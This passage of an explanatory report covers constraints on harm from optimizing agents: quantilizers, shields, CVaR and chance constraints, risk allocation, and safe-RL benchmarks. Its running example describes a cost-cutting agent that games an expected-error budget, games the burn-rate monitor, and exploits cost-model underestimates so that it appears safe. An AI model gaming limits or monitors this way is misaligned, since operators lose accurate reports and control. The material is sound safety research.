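Quantilizers have done only moderately well in tests. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tried them on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty goals. One goal rewarded a walking robot for leaning forward, and an ordinary optimizer made it lean until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the optimizers on the true objective in all three tasks. However, only one quantilizer, in the robot task, did substantially better than imitating people, and in the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.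 Carey's programs only approximated true quantilizers, so the results don't contradict the theory, but a company would have to use approximations too.

Carey also shows that the performance guarantee depends on what the goal leaves out. If the omitted effects can be very good as well as very bad, imitating people's ordinary behaviour has a better guarantee than quantilizing, because a quantilizer may multiply the harms in that behaviour without keeping the unmeasured benefits.

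It isn't clear how to build a quantilizer from a modern AI model, and a commenter on Forethought's newsletter calls training one an open problem. A commenter on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, points out that developers who train language models on human feedback already penalize them for moving too far from a base model. But that penalty applies to the average difference between the two models and doesn't cap the increase in each action's probability, so the 1/q bound doesn't follow.

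### Can a limit be zero?

Critics of zero budgets reply that zero risk is often impossible. The example service produces 20 errors even on a normal day, so no shield could keep errors at zero. Könighofer and colleagues note that when no safe action exists, the practical solution is to lower the safety requirement. For example, a delivery drone may be unable to rule out a collision with an erratically flying aircraft, so its operator may have to accept a small risk.

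Some shields are probabilistic and block an action only if it makes harm too likely. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court et al., 2025) offers a strict guarantee of this kind, both during and after training, if the operator knows how the safety-relevant parts of the system behave. The operator usually must also choose a time horizon, because even a tiny risk at each step becomes a near certainty over unlimited time. The probability limit and the horizon work much like a budget and its window.

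Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that makes four moves. At each move it can take a safe action or one with a 10% chance of disaster, and the total risk must not exceed 10%. If the shield checks only whether the risk from now on can stay within 10%, it will allow the dangerous action every time, and the total risk will reach 34%. To keep to the limit, the shield has to keep a budget, which means recording that the agent has already taken the dangerous action once.

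Supporters of constrained learning can also argue that a zero budget is simply a CMDP with d = 0. If costs are never negative, their average can be zero only if practically every run costs nothing, so the difference between limiting the average and limiting each run disappears. The definition works, but most of the methods built around budgets stop working:

- Burn rate divides by 1 − SLO, which is now zero.
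- Sauté RL divides by d to track the remaining budget.
- The Lagrange multiplier rises after each violation and can never fall, because the agent can never be below the limit.
- No policy is strictly inside the limit, so Slater's condition fails, and the theorem that Paternain and colleagues proved no longer applies.

A company could still use a budget if it counted hazards instead of losses. For instance, it might tolerate no outages from quota reductions but allow services to run with quotas below their needs for a total of one hour a month. Engineers could then measure the hazard and react before any user suffered. They would need trustworthy usage data, which Google lacked in 2021.

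Somebody also has to think of a hazard before it can be counted. Google says that STPA uncovers "unknown unknowns", and Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that analyses taking a few engineer-weeks each have found hundreds of scenarios. They don't say how many of these would have caused outages, or how many hazards the analyses missed. The rightsizer was relatively easy to analyse because it only adjusted quotas. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) argues that AI agents can behave in ways people would never have expected, and that more capable models will be harder to predict. A list of unsafe actions is likely to be much less complete for such an agent. A quantilizer doesn't need the list, but it gives up most of what makes a creative agent valuable.

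STPA also takes people's time. Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* calls it a human-driven process, and the company is adapting it to make it more practical for commercial software. Holthaus reports that registration for Google's first three-day workshop on the full method filled within days, but only about half the registrants came. Most people who have attended did not go on to analyse their own systems.

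## Does a limit on average harm prevent rare, very large harm?

When a zero budget is impossible, as it is for a total outage, someone has to decide how large a chance of failure to accept. Constrained learning usually limits expected harm, which counts a small chance of a huge failure the same as frequent small ones if the average harm is equal.

Suppose the cost-cutting agent can also save money by switching off the backup copy of the service for a day instead of running lean. An unprotected day saves $400, the same as a lean day, and normally causes no extra errors. But there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the main copy fails and takes the service down all day, so that all of the roughly 35,700 requests fail.

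An unprotected day adds about 36 errors on average, while a lean day adds 40, so an agent with a limit on expected errors will prefer to switch off the backup. With 440 errors left in its budget, it can do so on 12 days and save $4,800, compared with $4,400 for 11 lean days. A single outage would use up almost 36 four-week budgets, or nearly three years' worth. Lowering the limit would reduce the number of unprotected days, but the agent would still prefer them to lean days.

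The monitor gives no warning either, because the burn rate on an unprotected day stays at its normal 0.56 until the outage. If a freeze were the only control, the agent could leave the backup off permanently. In 97% of windows it would save $11,200, finish with 440 errors unused, and appear to have earned more autonomy.

### Limits on the bad outcomes

A chance constraint limits the probability that losses exceed a stated level. If C is the number of errors in a window, d is the limit and α is a small probability, then

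P(C > d) ≤ α

With d at 1,000 and α at 1%, the service must have at least a 99% chance of meeting its objective. Equivalently, the 99th percentile of C must be no more than 1,000. That percentile is the value at risk, which expresses the limit in units of loss and is the quantile that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's ledger charges.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst α of cases:

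CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, for u from 1 − α to 1

F⁻¹(u) is the loss that a fraction u of outcomes do not exceed. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that causes no loss in 90 runs out of 100 and a loss of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average loss is 10, but its CVaR for the worst 10% of runs is 100. The policy therefore meets a limit of 25 on average loss but exceeds the same limit on CVaR.

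A 99% chance constraint allows nine unprotected days, which carry a 0.9% chance of an outage, and also a tenth, which raises the chance to 0.996%. The constraint does not limit how bad the remaining 1% of windows can be, so the agent can still use all 440 ordinary errors on lean days. Its most profitable plan is ten unprotected days and 11 lean ones, which saves $8,400. The expected number of errors is then 1,357, more than under the plan the chance constraint was meant to improve on.

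CVaR counts the size of the outage. While the chance of an outage stays below 1%, all of that risk falls within the worst 1% of windows, so n unprotected days and no lean ones give

CVaR = 560 + 100 × 35.7n

Nine unprotected days bring CVaR to about 32,700 errors. Even one brings it to about 4,100, so a limit of 1,000 allows none.

| Limit on each window | Unprotected days | Lean days | Savings | Chance of this outage |
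|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected errors at most 1,000 | 12 | 0 | $4,800 | 1.2% |
| 99% chance of at most 1,000 errors | 10 | 11 | $8,400 | 1.0% |
| Both of these | 10 | 2 | $4,800 | 1.0% |
| 1% CVaR at most 1,000 errors | 0 | 11 | $4,400 | 0% |

In this example, replacing the limit on expected errors with a CVaR limit costs the company only $400 per window. The agent can also take a 1% chance of an outage again in every window. With ten unprotected days in each of 13 windows, the chance of at least one outage in a year is about 12%.

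Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's ledger would also miss this risk, because its 95th-percentile charge for an unprotected day is zero. If it instead charged the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, the charge would be about 714 errors. That is more than the 440 available, so the ledger would not allow the unprotected day.

### What investors do under a value-at-risk limit

Banks widely adopted value at risk in the 1990s, and economists then asked how an investor would behave under a value-at-risk limit. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, model a risk-averse investor who maximizes the expected utility of wealth at a future date. The investor trades continuously in a complete market, where some combination of trades can produce any pattern of payoffs. The only limit, set at the start, is that the probability of ending below a chosen floor must not exceed α.

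To meet the limit, the investor has to pay for protection against bad markets. Protection against the very worst markets costs the most, and the limit allows the investor to go without protection in a fraction α of cases, so the investor buys none for those markets. In good markets the investor behaves much as if there were no limit, and in moderately bad markets the investor's wealth ends exactly at the floor. In the worst markets the investor ends up poorer than an investor with no limit, having spent money on protection against moderate losses.

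The limit can also encourage risk-taking. When the market has fallen but may still recover, the investor sometimes holds more stock than an investor with no limit would. A recovery would bring wealth back to the floor, and a further fall would cause losses that the limit does not restrict.

Basak and Shapiro's numerical examples put the damage in proportion. Losses in the worst markets were only 1% to 10% larger than with no limit. The stronger argument against value at risk is that another limit did much better. It caps the expected shortfall below the floor:

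E[ξ × max(0, K − W)] ≤ ε

W is final wealth, K is the floor, ε is the most shortfall allowed, and ξ gives more weight to the states in which protection is expensive. Because the size of the shortfall now matters, the investor buys some protection even for the worst markets. In one example, with a three-month horizon and α at 5%, losses in those markets were almost twice as large under value at risk as under this limit. Across the examples, the ratio of the two losses ranged from about 1 to 16.

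This is a limit on an expectation, like the one that led the agent to switch off its backup, but it counts only losses beyond the floor. The equivalent for the agent would be a limit on expected errors above 1,000. The first 11 lean days would then count as zero and an unprotected day would count as about 35 errors, so a limit of, say, 10 would rule out unprotected days.

*Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* (2008) argues that earlier criticism of value at risk came from models that were static or inconsistent over time, and that the concerns disappear in a consistent model. *Portfolio management with dynamic risk limits*, a thesis, finds that reapplying a limit on either value at risk or expected loss partway through reduces extreme risks, although the limit on expected loss still controls them better.

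Reapplying the limit works less well against a sudden outage. Markets often fall gradually enough for an investor to sell, but the agent's service works normally until it stops. If the operator applied a 99% chance constraint every morning to that day alone, the 0.1% risk would meet it every time. Applying it to the next 28 days wouldn't help, because the calculation would leave out the risks already taken, as with the shield that was based only on future risk. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) notes the general problem that, under such a limit, the best plan at the start may not be the best way to continue.

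The agent also differs from Basak and Shapiro's investor because the investor dislikes losses, while an agent that maximizes only savings gives no weight to the size of an outage. It is closer to a trader whose employer bears the extreme losses. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) reports that Armstrong and Brigo showed that neither value at risk nor expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, restrains such a trader in a complete market. The trader can find positions that nearly always make money but on rare occasions lose an enormous amount.

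This weakens the case for CVaR, which works in the table partly because the agent has only two ways to save. Suppose it finds a third that also saves $400 but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of the same outage. Its 1% CVaR is 100 times its expected loss, or about 36 errors, so the agent will again prefer the outage risk to a lean day. Under the CVaR limit, an outage has to be 100 times rarer to be acceptable. That may be enough, but an agent that is free to search for new ways to save can look for ones with an outage risk that low.

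*The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* suggests limiting expected utility as the risk manager would judge it. An operator could do this with a penalty that rises faster than the number of errors, so that one large outage counts for more than many small failures with the same total number of errors. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) instead recommends applying the usual limits throughout the trading period, but this has the drawback already described when losses are sudden.

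### Dividing a mission's risk among its steps

The case for chance constraints is stronger in robotics, where failure often means losing the vehicle. One submarine crash into the seabed can't be many times worse than another, so the operator mostly needs to know the probability of failure.

Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, use the example of a racing driver who wants to finish quickly with at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. The limit covers the whole race, but the driver has to choose a safety margin at every moment. The link between them is Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities:

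P(failure at any step) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T

Here δ_t is the most risk the plan may take at step t. If these allowances add up to no more than the mission's limit, the total risk stays within that limit. A good driver takes most of the risk at the corners, where driving close to the wall saves time, and keeps well away from the walls on the straights.

Their algorithm finds such a division by repeated adjustment:

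1. Give every step an equal share of the risk and plan the best route.
2. Find the steps where the route doesn't come up against its safety margin, and take back some of the risk they aren't using.
3. Share that risk among the steps where the margin does restrict the route.
4. Plan again, and stop when the route no longer improves.

Ono and Williams simulated an underwater vehicle that had to stay close to the floor of Monterey Bay with at most a 5% chance of hitting it. Their plan averaged 55 metres above the seabed and had a 3.7% chance of a collision. An older, more cautious method averaged 99 metres and had almost no chance of one. A method based on random samples averaged 51 metres, but its 8.5% collision risk was over the limit. It also took eight minutes to plan 100 seconds of travel.

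For the cost-cutting agent, each unprotected day uses 0.1 percentage points of risk, so a limit of 1% again allows ten such days. If the backup costs more to run on busy days, switching it off then saves more, so the planner would do so on the ten busiest days, when an outage would affect the most users.

Risk allocation also connects chance constraints with constrained learning. The usual CMDP methods require a sum of costs at each step, but the probability of any failure during a mission isn't such a sum. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) limits the expected number of failed steps instead. Each failed step has a cost of 1, and the algorithm searches for the right multiplier λ. By Boole's inequality, any policy that meets this limit also meets the limit on the probability of any failure. The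 approximation is close when the risks are small and independent. For ten unprotected days, it gives 1%, compared with the true 0.996%.

An unprotected day saves $400 and adds 0.001 expected outages, so the company saves $400,000 per expected outage. Product managers may find it easier to judge whether saving $400,000 justifies an outage than whether a 1% chance of one is acceptable.

Researchers have since applied the idea to groups of agents. *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (2025) gives several navigating agents one risk budget and moves unused risk to agents that can't find a route within their share. In another version, the agents' demand for risk sets its price. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) divides a risk budget among the steps of a language-model system and proves that equal shares give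 the best worst-case guarantee. The proof assumes that each step's limit still holds after the earlier steps have succeeded, but nobody has yet verified this for that system.

### Training an agent to avoid the worst cases

An agent can also learn under a CVaR limit. Researchers often rewrite CVaR as

CVaR_α(C) = min over t of { t + E[max(0, C − t)] / α }

Here t is a threshold that marks roughly where the worst cases begin. Only costs above t count, and they are divided by α. If t is 1,000 errors and α is 1%, each expected error above 1,000 counts 100 times. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* holds t and the multiplier λ fixed while it improves the policy, then adjusts both.

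Limiting the CVaR of a whole run is harder than limiting an average because the effect of one error depends on how many others occur in the same run. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual step-by-step calculation therefore doesn't work. The standard remedy adds a variable to the state, much as Sauté RL adds the remaining budget, but it can leave the agent with few rewards to learn from during the run. The paper proposes a version with rewards at every step.

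Tetteh and Fleming tested how well a limit on average cost also limits the cost of the worst runs. They used five standard algorithms to train simulated robots to navigate among hazards, with an average-cost limit of 25 per run. The worst 10% of runs had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average, so they don't show whether meeting it prevents very large harm. Constrained policy optimization met the limit on one task, with an average cost of 19, but its worst 10% of runs averaged 139.

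Stronger limits did not fix this on the navigation tasks, where the researchers tried four approaches, including two that used CVaR and one modelled on Sauté RL. As the penalties rose, the robots stopped doing anything useful, and the worst runs were still far over the limit. But on simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods kept the worst runs within the limit without giving up much reward. In single trials, training with a lower limit on average cost was enough.

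Tetteh and Fleming suggest that tail control works when the agent can reliably find behaviour that is both safe and rewarding. This explanation is tentative, because they tested only eight tasks and all the successes were running tasks. It fits the cost-cutting agent, which can always run lean instead. But lowering the limit on average harm wouldn't work for that agent, because its safer option does more harm on average.

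When there is no such alternative, avoiding bad outcomes can greatly reduce the average return. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a planner tested in a simulation of spacecraft visiting several targets. The planner reduced the chance of an overall loss from 12.9% to 7.5%, but it also reduced the average return by about a quarter. It penalized variance instead of limiting CVaR.

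### Probabilities for events nobody has seen

These calculations assume that somebody knows the 1 in 1,000 probability. Ono and colleagues likewise assume that the planner knows how likely every disturbance is. Space missions can sometimes come close to meeting this assumption. Before the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the atmosphere, operators compared the estimated probability of a safe landing with thresholds of 91% and 96% to decide whether to correct the course. A company whose service has never had a total outage has much less evidence for estimating the probability of one.

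Testing the agent may not reveal the problem. Suppose the company simulates 100 windows, each with one unprotected day. In nine out of ten such tests, no outage will occur, and the estimated 1% CVaR will be 560 errors when the true figure is about 4,100. If one outage occurs, the estimate will jump to about 36,000. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, find that estimates based on counting violations or on CVaR become unreliable when violations are rare.

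Another method uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large loss using only the loss's mean and variance. This keeps the estimate stable when costs occur often. But in a record with no outages, the variance also appears to be zero, so this method wouldn't detect the agent's risk either. With the true variance, it would greatly overestimate the risk. For a single unprotected day, the inequality puts the chance of exceeding 1,000 errors at no more than 89%, when the real chance is 0.1%.

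Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, ask how confident an operator can be after a given number of trials. They start by treating every failure probability as equally plausible and update after each trial. After s trials without a failure, the confidence that the true probability is below p is

1 − (1 − p)^(s + 1)

A year without an outage gives only 31% confidence that the daily outage risk is below 1 in 1,000. Reaching 95% confidence takes about 3,000 days without an outage, or more than eight years. For the 1 in 100,000 risk that the CVaR limit did not catch, reaching 95% confidence takes about 820 years.

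The company can collect this evidence with the backup in place, because its logs record failures of the main copy even when the backup hides them from users. It can also pool the records of similar services. A thousand services would provide 300,000 days of evidence in ten months. However, the formula treats those days as independent, and a fault that brings down all the services at once could be missing from the record. In finance, *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* shows that investors who overlook or underestimate sudden price jumps fail to meet their value-at-risk limits.

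Dividing a risk budget requires more accurate risk estimates. Banerjee and Raju split an allowed failure probability equally across three kinds of risk and every step, then subtract a margin for estimation error. With a 1% limit and 28 daily steps, each share is 1/84 of 1%, or about 1 in 8,400. If the estimates could be off by more than that, the margin would use up the whole share and the agent couldn't act.

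An operator with little evidence can use a pessimistic estimate of the risk. After a year without an outage, Belzner and Wirsing's formula gives 95% confidence that the daily risk is below about 1 in 120. At that rate, an unprotected day would add about 290 expected errors, and even an agent with a limit on the average would choose to run lean. But after about 3,000 days without an outage, the figure would be back to 36 errors, fewer than on a lean day.

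## Do learned policies keep within their limits?

An operator who has chosen a limit, whether on average errors or on the worst windows, needs an agent that stays within it. Most theorems about constrained learning assume exact calculations or unlimited training. Real agents use neural networks trained for a limited time on noisy data, so only experiments can show how well they stay within a limit. Nearly all the experiments use simulated robots, which can crash without hurting anyone.

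An agent can exceed its limit during training, after training, or when conditions later change. Staying within the limit at one stage doesn't guarantee that the agent will do so at the others.

### The first large comparison

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for testing constrained learning. Three robots (a point, a wheeled car and a four-legged machine) have to reach goals, press buttons or push a box around a cluttered arena. Each combination of robot and activity has two levels of difficulty, for a total of 18 tasks. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and every step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the episode's total. The researchers limited this total to an average of 25 per episode and trained each algorithm three times on each task.

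They compared Lagrangian methods, which adjust the penalty for a violation as the agent learns, with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which restricts each change to the policy. The table gives results as percentages of those from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, when trained ignoring violations. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) is an older algorithm of the same kind as PPO.

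| Method | Reward | Final excess over the limit | Unsafe steps during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with no limit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 24% | 3% | 25% |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 33% | 2% | 27% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |

CPO has a mathematical guarantee for every update, yet it removed less than half of the excess over the limit. Ray and colleagues attribute this to the approximations CPO needs in practice. The Lagrangian methods, which have no such guarantee, came close to the limit, but doing so reduced their reward by at least two-thirds.

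With the four-legged robot, the two Lagrangian methods earned 0% and 5% of the unconstrained reward. The robot could learn to walk when it ignored the costs, but it didn't learn to walk safely. A robot that does little of its task can still have a low cost, so a low cost is a good result only if the robot also does the task.

### Finished policies on newer benchmarks

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger comparison in *CRAX*, testing seven constrained methods on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained each method ten times on each of these 24 versions, for 500 million steps. They kept the limit of 25 and called a final policy safe if its average cost was below it. The last column of the table shows on how many versions each method earned the most reward of any safe method.

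| Method | Safe on easy tasks | Safe on medium tasks | Safe on hard tasks | Best safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with no limit | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 |
| Fixed penalty | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 1 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 2 |
| Lagrange multiplier with PID control | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 1 |
| Sauté RL | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 1 |
| P3O (raises the penalty after violations) | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 |
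| FOCOPS (restricts each policy change) | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 6 |
| CRPO (alternates between reward and cost) | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 |

The fixed penalty worked on most of the easy tasks but failed on most of the hard ones, which supports the argument for stating a limit instead of choosing a penalty. The plain Lagrangian method was safe on 23 of the 24 versions but seldom earned the most reward. Sauté RL behaved on most tasks much like PPO with no limit. Its guarantee requires an infinite penalty, which no working program can apply.

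The rankings by reward are less reliable than the safety results. Changing one general PPO setting raised three methods' rewards on a box-pushing task from 25–34 to about 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS. Costs stayed near the limit under most settings for the two Lagrangian methods and FOCOPS. Tomilin and colleagues also found that three training runs can agree by chance, making a result look more certain than it is. Safety Gym's results came from three runs per task.

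An average within the limit can still include many episodes that exceed it. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, counted such episodes in a driving simulator, using PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and the same limit of 25. In the lightest traffic, 18% of drives exceeded the limit and 14% exceeded four times the limit. With the heaviest traffic and the largest map, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the drives over the limit therefore exceeded it by a wide margin. In the heaviest traffic, the average must also have been over 25, because almost a third of drives exceeded 100. The test roads came from the set used in training, so unfamiliar roads can't explain the failures.

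If the cost-cutting agent did as badly as the cars in heavy traffic, the service would miss its objective in about five of the year's 13 windows. In four of those, the service would produce more than 4,000 errors against a budget of 1,000.

### Violations during training

Stooke and colleagues saw costs swing or overshoot on most Safety Gym tasks with the ordinary Lagrangian method. A larger step size reduced the swings, but the penalty then jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward. The proportional term in PID control avoided this loss of reward. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which describes a successor to Safety Gym, also found that PID control kept policies out of the most unsafe range more of the time, with similar rewards.

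*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most of the algorithms tested still struggled to find a consistently safe policy, because training kept oscillating near the limit.

Comparing only the finished policies can hide these violations. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four methods throughout training on the easy tasks. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to run without breaking a speed limit. All four methods ended within the cost limit, but three exceeded it earlier in training. P3O's average overshoot during training was larger than the limit itself. For the example service, that would mean an average of more than 1,000 errors over budget per window while the agent learned. P3O also earned the best safe reward more often than any other method, so an operator who looked only at the final results might well choose it.

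Some violations are unavoidable for agents that learn what is unsafe only by doing it. Ray and colleagues suggest giving such agents a memory or a model of their surroundings. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead takes a method designed to stay within limits on expected cost throughout learning, with high probability, and extends it to limits on the probability of failure.

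If a company trains its agent in a simulator instead, the agent's safety in the live service depends partly on how closely the simulator matches that service.

### When conditions change

The simplest change is a new limit. Tomilin and colleagues trained the Lagrangian method with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and it adapted to each. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. Product managers who tighten an objective may therefore lose more savings than they would expect from the last time they loosened it.

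An agent can be harder to keep within a limit if it was first trained without one. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO on the hard tasks with no limit, then continued training with constrained methods. This helped on one walking task. But when a robot arm had to reach a target without touching hazards, every method except FOCOPS finished over the limit. A company that first trains its agent to save money and adds the error budget later could have the same trouble.

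The surroundings can also change. Rao and colleagues tested finished policies on 11 simulated tasks in which an adversary tried to disturb the robot. They set the cost limit at zero and ran 1,500 trials of each method on each task. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier had an average cost above zero on all 11 tasks. The average was below 2 on nine tasks, but it was 153 on one. The spread between training runs on that task suggests that one of the five runs had an average cost of about 760, while the other four had almost none. An operator who had trained the agent only once could easily have missed the problem.

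A zero limit is an unusually severe test for a Lagrangian method, since the multiplier can never fall. Rao and colleagues' own method did much better, with an average cost of no more than 0.03 on any task. It learns to predict both future safety and future reward, and it trains against the adversary. However, the guarantee behind it doesn't strictly hold for neural networks. The method also assumes that the agent can see the full state of its surroundings and has a well-defined measure of how close it is to danger, but a live service seldom provides either.

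The disturbances researchers choose in advance may not resemble the ones that occur. *RobustRLlib* (2026) notes that an agent that copes with one kind of change, such as delayed observations, may not cope with another, such as altered actions. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents that manage simulated diabetes patients. It says most research on changed conditions has measured reward and left safety largely unexplored. Researchers have much less evidence about this stage than about finished policies in familiar surroundings.

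### Language models and robots that follow instructions

Researchers have also applied constrained learning to language models. Developers commonly train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a second model that predicts people's ratings. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues collected separate ratings for helpfulness and harm, and trained a model to predict each. They then used a Lagrange multiplier to maximize helpfulness while limiting the average predicted harm. Human reviewers judged about 53% of the model's answers to the test questions harmful before this training, and about 2% after three rounds of it.

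That is a large improvement over the original model, but the limit was still an average. Harmless answers had negative costs, so a batch of very harmless answers could make up for a harmful one. An error budget doesn't allow this, because a successful request never cancels a failed one.

For robots, the best-known example is SafeVLA (2025), which trains a vision-language-action model to turn camera images and written instructions into movements. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), SafeVLA gives each kind of safety cost its own budget and provokes unsafe behaviour during training so that the robot can learn from it. SafeVLA's developers reported that it reduced total safety costs by about 84% compared with the best earlier method, with a slightly higher task success rate.

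Later work shows that after training has greatly reduced an agent's harm, it may still be possible to remove more than half of what remains. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) argue that penalties on expected cost often leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. Their method estimates whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. Training aims for reward while it can, and for recovery near danger. Across five benchmarks, the method averaged 57% less safety cost than SafeVLA and raised the task success rate by 0.13.

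### Trusting a learned measure of cost

In Safety Gym, the simulator counts every unsafe contact exactly. Language models and camera-guided robots often have no such count, so another model has to estimate the harm. Tayal and Nambi use a vision-language model to score safety against a written rubric, so people don't have to label the harm by hand. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot on collision risks estimated by a model that predicts future video.

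A plausible cost signal may not measure what it seems to. Tetteh and Fleming used CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a description, to look for signs of danger in a racing simulator. None of CLIP's scores rose during the 40 steps before a collision, and the danger score had almost no effect on the Lagrange multiplier.

In the driving simulator, adding CLIP's scores nevertheless reduced the share of drives with a cost more than four times the limit from 32% to 19% in the heaviest traffic. The scores changed training mainly by adding a bonus for scenes that CLIP rated as desirable, rather than by warning of collisions. Some of the improvement may have come from doing less: 29% of drives with the added scores had no cost but also very little reward, compared with 5% without them. In the lightest traffic, the share of drives with very high costs rose from 14% to 33%.

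Training can also make a good cost model less reliable, because the agent looks for actions whose errors the model underestimates. Suppose the cost-cutting agent finds another way to save $400 a day that causes 40 extra errors a day, but the learned model predicts only 10. If the agent uses it on all 28 days, the predicted total is 840 errors, while users experience 1,680. This can happen even if the model is accurate about every other action.

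A language model that keeps raising a learned score eventually produces worse answers. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses constraints to stop each score from rising past the point where it is still useful. This resembles Google's practice of treating an availability target as a maximum as well as a minimum. But to find where to cap each score, the researchers needed a separate measure of quality that they trusted more than the scores.

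Ray and colleagues expect a learned constraint to carry over to new tasks better than a learned reward, because a rule such as not hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. This is a conjecture, and it concerns harms that people can easily describe.

Human reviewers confirmed the fall in harmful answers, which suggests that a learned cost model can be good enough to train with. But the same model shouldn't also be used to measure harm against the error budget, because any harm it underestimates in training will be undercounted there too.

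### Cutting cloud costs under a reliability objective

The agents most like the one in the running example adjust computing resources for online services. *FIRM* (Qiu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) is one of them. When a service made up of many small programs responds too slowly, FIRM identifies the programs responsible and uses reinforcement learning to change their share of processors, memory and other resources. In tests on four such services, it reduced violations of the service level objective by a factor of up to 16 and the processor capacity requested by up to 62%. Its single reward combines meeting the objective with using resources efficiently, so FIRM follows a chosen trade-off between the two instead of a limit.

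A service could still miss its objective after a reduction of this size. If 3.2% of requests failed before, a 16-fold reduction would leave 0.2% failing, twice what a 99.9% objective allows. The two "up to" figures may also come from different tests. Still, the results show that savings and reliability can improve together when the previous settings were poor. The trade-off in the running example appears only after the easy improvements have been made.

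Training is a greater concern on a live service. *AWARE* (Qiu, Mao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that learns when to add or remove capacity. An existing rule-based controller helps to run the service until the learned policy is good enough. This reduced violations of the objective during training by a factor of 16.9. It also raised processor utilization by 47.5% and memory utilization by 39.2%, so less of the capacity that customers paid for stood idle. Much of the protection came from the rule-based controller, which didn't depend on what the agent had learned.

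*SafeOR-Gym* (2025) tests constrained learning on industrial planning problems, which are closer to resource allocation than robot walking is. Several algorithms performed differently in evaluation than in training. Lagrangian methods that learn from stored experience could misjudge both reward and safety, because that experience came from older policies. P3O could struggle when a small change in the plan makes a safe result unsafe. CPO and FOCOPS kept to their limits comparatively well, although CPO had done badly on Safety Gym.

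The best algorithm therefore depends on the problem, and good results with simulated robots are a poor guide to choosing one for a cloud service. A service often has the kind of sharp boundary that caused problems for P3O. It may run well at 85% of capacity but fail a large share of requests soon after demand exceeds 100%.

### Adding a check at run time

Several of these researchers recommend combining training with a separate check on each action. *VLSA* (2025) argues that training like SafeVLA's treats safety as a soft goal, and adds a layer that enforces explicit constraints while the robot works. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that such filters greatly reduced or eliminated violations during training, with rewards equal to or higher than those from constrained learning. In the diabetes simulations, a shield improved safety for patients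 unlike those in the training data, without retraining the policy.

Filters have drawbacks too. In Rao and colleagues' experiments, a safety filter kept average costs at or below 0.35 on all 11 tasks, but it earned less reward than their trained method on ten of them. The filter stepped in only when the robot was close to danger, and the policy it corrected had learned nothing about safety. A robot moves erratically when it keeps heading for the boundary and being pushed back.

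Training and checking work well together because a trained agent seldom needs to be stopped. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023) used a constrained policy to suggest a path for a car on a simulated highway. A conventional planner then computed the final path under explicit rules against collisions. The combination was safer and performed better than either alone.

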